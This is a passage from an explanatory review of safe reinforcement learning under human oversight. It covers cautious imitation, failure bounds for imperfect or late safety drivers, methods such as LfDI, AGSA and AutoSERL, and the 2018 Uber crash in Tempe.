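| Delegative learner | A finite list that includes the true world and the mentor | Avoid traps and sometimes choose the best action | Nearly the best possible average reward | Yes, for few hypotheses |

The cautious imitator can also serve as a base policy for reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers training in which a learner seeks reward but is penalized for departing from the base policy. An ordinary Bayesian imitator is a risky base because it gives some probability to actions merely because it hasn't ruled them out. Using the cautious imitator as the base constrains the learner at least as strictly as using the mentor's own policy would. The paper acknowledges that a continuing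 need for human help may be a significant drawback.

### How realistic the assumptions are

All the methods in the table require the truth to be among the possibilities the learner considers. Cohen and colleagues concede that a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly, and can only suggest that a good approximation might still be safe.

Local generalization also depends on how states are described. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-ray images, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the assumption may fail for a description based on width, and a better description would place the two spots far apart. The learner needs the correct distances between states but not the full description. The theory also assumes that the learner sees the complete state, so it does not cover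 the bridge whose rotten planks are invisible to the robot's camera.

Even when the assumption holds, L may be very large. If moving one centimetre near the edge can turn a safe action into a fatal one, L is at least 100 per metre. This is 1,000 times the value used above, and the bound on regret grows in proportion. Some assumption of this kind is still necessary. If only the mentor's exact action were safe in each state, the learner would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues proved that this is impossible with few queries, even when the set of policies has finite VC dimension and the states are smoothed.

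Recognising unfamiliar states is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The proofs assume a perfect detector, but ensemble variance and other practical signals for calling a human miss some unfamiliar states and flag some familiar ones. Suppose the robot enters 100,000 unfamiliar states and its detector misses one in 1,000. It then acts without help in 100 of them. If half of those actions are wrong and each mistake carries a 5% risk of ruin, the robot's chance of survival is about 8%, however small its losses in familiar states.

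Most of the guarantees are also relative to the mentor. A mentor with a 0.01% risk of catastrophe per step avoids catastrophe for 10,000 steps only 37% of the time, and a learner that performs equally well has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that they may be better avoided if no such mentor exists.

Acting safely is easier than recognising danger in someone else's behaviour. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor watching a learner may not notice that a complicated series of actions is leading to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. An overseer who blocks actions has to notice this danger, but a mentor who answers queries only has to choose a good action in the current state.

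However, that action has to be available in time. In all these models, the mentor answers every query before the learner's next action, and the environment does not change in the meantime. This is reasonable for a robot that can stop safely wherever it is. A robot already sliding toward the edge would have needed to ask several steps earlier, when its state may still have looked familiar. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a mentor may not always be available and suggests that learners might become cautious after bad but survivable experiences, as people do after food poisoning, but its model does not include this kind of learning.

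## Late, mistaken and tired overseers

The mentors in the last section answer every question before the learner acts. But a safety driver in a car that is learning to drive has to notice danger unprompted, react while the car keeps moving, and then steer well.

### Counting missed dangers

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) trains cars under a human who can take the wheel. It gives an upper bound on V, the expected number of failures during training, with a failure t steps ahead weighted by γ^t. The bound depends on two human error rates. The first, ε, is the chance that the human's own action in a state is unsafe. The second, κ, is the chance per step that the learner takes an unsafe action and the human lets it through.

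If the human drove alone, V would be at most ε/(1 − γ). Sharing control can make this worse only on steps where the learner's action goes through. Such an action can fail at once, which κ covers, or lead to a state where the human would fail later, which adds at most γε/(1 − γ). Adding this up over the run gives

V ≤ [ε + κ + γεK/(1 − γ)]/(1 − γ),

where K measures how wide a range of actions the human tolerates. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.0001, κ = 0.001 and K = 1, the bound is 1.1 failures. Huang and colleagues print ε² in the last term, as Li and colleagues did when they introduced the bound for HACO, but both proofs support only ε.

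A direct count does better. The executed action is unsafe only if the human is driving and errs, or if the human misses the learner's error, so

V ≤ (ε + κ)/(1 − γ),

which is 0.11 with the same numbers. This is below even the printed formula, so that formula holds despite the slip in its proof.

The miss rate κ depends on the learner as well as the human. If the learner proposes something unsafe on 2% of steps and the human misses 5% of these, κ is 0.001, and 30,000 steps of training would lead to about 30 failures. Li and colleagues counted a similar number in practice, about 30 collisions in 30,000 supervised steps, or 1.0 per thousand. The strongest learner without a human had about 2,770 collisions in a million steps, or 2.8 per thousand.

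Researchers can calculate κ when the overseer is a program. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021), an expert program takes over whenever its own probability of choosing the learner's action is below η. An unsafe action therefore passes only if the expert would choose it with probability at least η, which limits the misses to ε/η. With ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.1, the limit is 0.001. For a human overseer, researchers have to assume κ or measure it.

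The assumption about ε is even stricter, because it covers every state in which the human might take over. If a car is five metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres per second, no action is safe and the human's error rate there is 100%. The bound therefore holds only if the human never takes over too late. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues required the human expert to fail no more than once.

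### Reaction time

If an overseer takes 0.7 to 1.5 seconds to react, a car moving at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) travels 14 to 30 metres before the overseer's first action takes effect. Firm braking, at 8 metres per second squared, then takes another 25 metres, so the overseer has to recognise the danger 39 to 55 metres before the obstacle. During the reaction time, a policy that acts ten times a second will have chosen 7 to 15 more actions.

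These figures apply to a person who is already watching the road with a foot near the brake. In practice, people also hesitate. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found that people supervising a simulated car sometimes intervened late without being prompted to. Sometimes they didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw the car slowly going wrong and waited to see whether it would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues graded these delays but did not time them in seconds.

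Slowing the environment down, as in the Atari experiments, removes the problem, but nobody can do that on a public road.

### Early and late takeovers

An overseer can allow for reaction time by stepping in sooner, but this changes what the learner sees. Suppose a car is 1.5 metres from the edge of the road and drifts towards it at half a metre per second, so that it will leave the road in three seconds. If the overseer needs 1.5 seconds to react and one second to straighten the car, the decision has to come within the first half-second, when the car has drifted only 25 centimetres. The learner might well have corrected such a small drift on its own.

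If the human always takes over that early, the training data contain almost nothing from the outer metre of the road. The learner may then drive off the first time it drifts further without help, like a clone trained only on recordings of an expert driving well. Taking over later gives the learner examples of how to come back from the edge, but the car may go over it first.

Zhu and colleagues found that late takeovers trained a less robust policy, although they might be expected to make it more robust, much as added noise does. They trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of expert data. The expert was a program, and the sets differed in how late it had stepped in. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Runs also ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

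Their explanation is that a late takeover teaches the learner to recover from a mistake but not to avoid it. The experiment doesn't show how early is too early, because even the expert who took over soonest waited until some error had built up.

### Learning from late takeovers

Expert Intervention Learning, which treats a fixed number of steps before each takeover as bad, has trouble when the delay varies. A short window misses the original mistake, while a long one also condemns actions that were fine. Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), estimates a cost for each action instead. It assumes that the human takes over at step t once the errors in the last w steps add up to more than a threshold α:

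c(s, a) at step t − w + … + c(s, a) at step t > α.

A distracted or trusting human has a higher α. Since people can't state such a number precisely, they choose one of four levels after the takeover:

1. The car made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It made a serious one, such as an error that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It would have crashed without immediate action.
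4. It crashed anyway.

These levels let the system compare stretches of driving. If one stretch led to a takeover at level 3 and another, supervised at level 2, led to none, the first must have the higher total cost. The system can't rank a stretch with a takeover at level 1 against a stretch without one at level 3, because the laxer overseer might have ignored worse driving. The system trains a network to match these comparisons. If the network's total costs for two stretches are 3 and 1, it gives a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%, that the first is worse.

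Comparisons alone don't constrain the costs enough, so the system also adds random noise to the human's actions and trains the network to output a cost equal to the size of the noise. The policy then learns to copy the human wherever the human drove and to choose low-cost actions everywhere, including in the long drift before a late takeover.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with human experts on three simulated driving tasks. The table shows the percentage of test runs that ended in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of it.

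| Task | HG-DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 85 | 100 | 34 |
| Roundabout | 36 | 30 | 24 |
| Left turn at a junction | 45 | 44 | 40 |

On the motorway, the LfDI car also travelled nearly twice as far as the HG-DAgger car. It completed the roundabout in 72% of runs, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger, but completed the left turn no more often. Expert Intervention Learning did worst on the motorway, where its car drove fast and crashed every time, because it counted much of the bad driving before late takeovers as good.

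Part of the improvement came from runs that nobody supervised, with crashes that would be acceptable only in a simulator. LfDI labelled every crash in these runs as level 4. Without the runs, the failure rate on the motorway rose from 34% to 50%. With rough labels in place of the humans' own assessments, it was 58%. LfDI also didn't fully make up for late takeovers on the humanoid. It scored 3,863 with them, more than HG-DAgger did with the same data but less than HG-DAgger did with prompt takeovers.

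### Poor corrections

An overseer may take over in time and still drive badly, for example over a slow network connection or with an unfamiliar controller. RLIF learns from the timing of takeovers instead of copying the human's actions, so it tolerates bad driving but needs good timing. AGSA, the method Xue, An and Yan present in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, needs neither from the human. It relies on people's judgement after the event, which Xue, An and Yan expect to be more accurate than split-second decisions.

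A second learning program, the gating agent, estimates the long-term value of calling the human and of leaving the learner in control, and picks the option with the higher value. When the gating agent calls, the human says whether the call was justified, drives for a few steps, and then says whether this stretch went better than the previous one. These two judgements determine the gating agent's reward. As in RLIF, the learner gets a penalty for the step before each handover, but it never trains on the human's actions.

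In simulated control tasks, programs with about 20%, 50% and 100% of the best policy's skill stood in for the human. With the weakest stand-in on HalfCheetah, AGSA scored 83 and RLIF scored 21, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. On Hopper, the two methods scored almost the same. When each takeover lasted ten steps instead of four, AGSA's average score on Hopper fell from 94 to 31.

However, these stand-ins judged much better than they drove, because their verdicts came from the task's true rewards and from value functions. Xue and colleagues' guarantee depends heavily on accurate judgment. If the reward model learned from people's preferences is off by at most e per step, the shared driving can fall short of the better of human and learner by as much as 2e/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, a policy that earns up to 1 per step can collect at most 100 points, and an error of 0.001 allows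 a shortfall of up to 20.

Xue and colleagues also tested AGSA with students who had little or no experience with the driving simulator, and added random control delays. Each method trained for 20,000 steps. The safety cost counts collisions and departures from the road.

| Method | Steps that needed a human | Safety cost in training | Test success | Safety cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
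| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 17% | 6.1 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% | 3.9 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 0% | 8.4 |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% | 5.8 |

PVP had reached 86% in its own tests, with twice as many steps and no added delays, so imperfect supervision may have made it perform much worse. AGSA had the fewest accidents in training, although nobody watched the car between calls. Its finished policy had more accidents per drive than RLIF's, which may be because it got further, since the two policies had about the same safety cost relative to reward. Either way, AGSA's policy is far from safe, with a 40% success rate and nearly six safety violations per drive.

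### Attention and the Tempe crash

Participants in Xue and colleagues' study rated the concentration they needed at 4.7 out of 5 for RLIF and 1.6 for AGSA, and their anxiety at 4.3 and 2.0. Researchers limit this strain with short sessions and long breaks, but a company that tests cars all day asks much more of its overseers. Li and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour and Xue and colleagues' at most 30 minutes, and both gave participants at least three hours' rest afterwards.

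On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Highway Accident Report*, the operator had been running the car for only about 19 minutes. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on a phone and did not see the pedestrian in time.

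The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact (Smart Cities Dive). A person who needs 0.7 to 1.5 seconds to react could have done little with a warning then. An operator watching the road might have had several seconds to react. Such late detection is a serious problem for any gate that calls the human only after it has detected the danger itself.

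Uber had also removed other safeguards. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking and a system to check that the driver was alert, but both were off whenever the computer drove. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, while some competitors used two. Kelly and colleagues also used two people in their experiment with a real car. One corrected the learner through a second steering wheel and pedals, and the other only monitored the car.

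Attention is probably hardest to maintain when the learner is nearly good enough. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues raised the threshold for takeovers as the policy improved, because they assumed that people come to trust it. Suppose the learner's unsafe actions become 20 times rarer, falling from 2% of steps to 0.1%, while the human goes from missing 5% of them to missing half. κ then falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, so failures only halve.

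### Training without constant watching

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to replace the human's interventions with fixed rules. Their system, AutoSERL, trains a robot arm on tasks such as inserting a plug or opening a drawer, and derives all its interventions from one recorded demonstration:

- **Staying near the path:** A window slides along the recorded path as the run goes on. If the arm is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the window, the system moves it to that point, unless this would take it backwards.
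- **Getting unstuck:** If the arm has made almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system moves it back to a safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration.
- **Letting go:** Once the arm completes a run with fewer than ten interventions, the system switches off all help for good.

After 8 to 45 minutes of training, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each of six tasks. SERL, the same kind of learner with 20 demonstrations but no interventions, succeeded in at most 20 of 50 after the same training time. HIL-SERL, with a human making corrections, also reached 50 out of 50. It was faster than AutoSERL on one task, equally fast on two and slower on three. It took 70 minutes to learn to hang up a spoon, while AutoSERL took 35.

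The learner improved on the demonstration in the plug task, shortening a clumsy 99-step path to 54 steps. But the rules depend on one another. The arm learned more slowly with the sliding window but no recovery rule than it did with no help, because the window could lead it into positions where it got stuck. When the help never ended, performance on the drawer task peaked and then declined, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to overreliance on the corrections.

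AutoSERL's rules check the arm at every step without fatigue, but they protect only against dangers that the demonstration avoided. The recorded path keeps clear of fixed obstacles, so an arm that stays near it does too, but the rules do not respond to a person's hand reaching into the workspace during training. The arm also had little chance to do damage, since it could move no more than 4 centimetres sideways from its starting position. Liu and colleagues report success rates and training times but not the number of collisions, and they acknowledge that a single path cannot show how to recover from very varied failures.

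People still had to label the rewards by hand, judging whether each attempt had succeeded. This is much easier than guarding the arm, because a late or distracted judgement can be corrected afterwards. But the arm keeps exploring after the system switches off both automatic guards, and one successful run is weak evidence that the arm no longer needs them.
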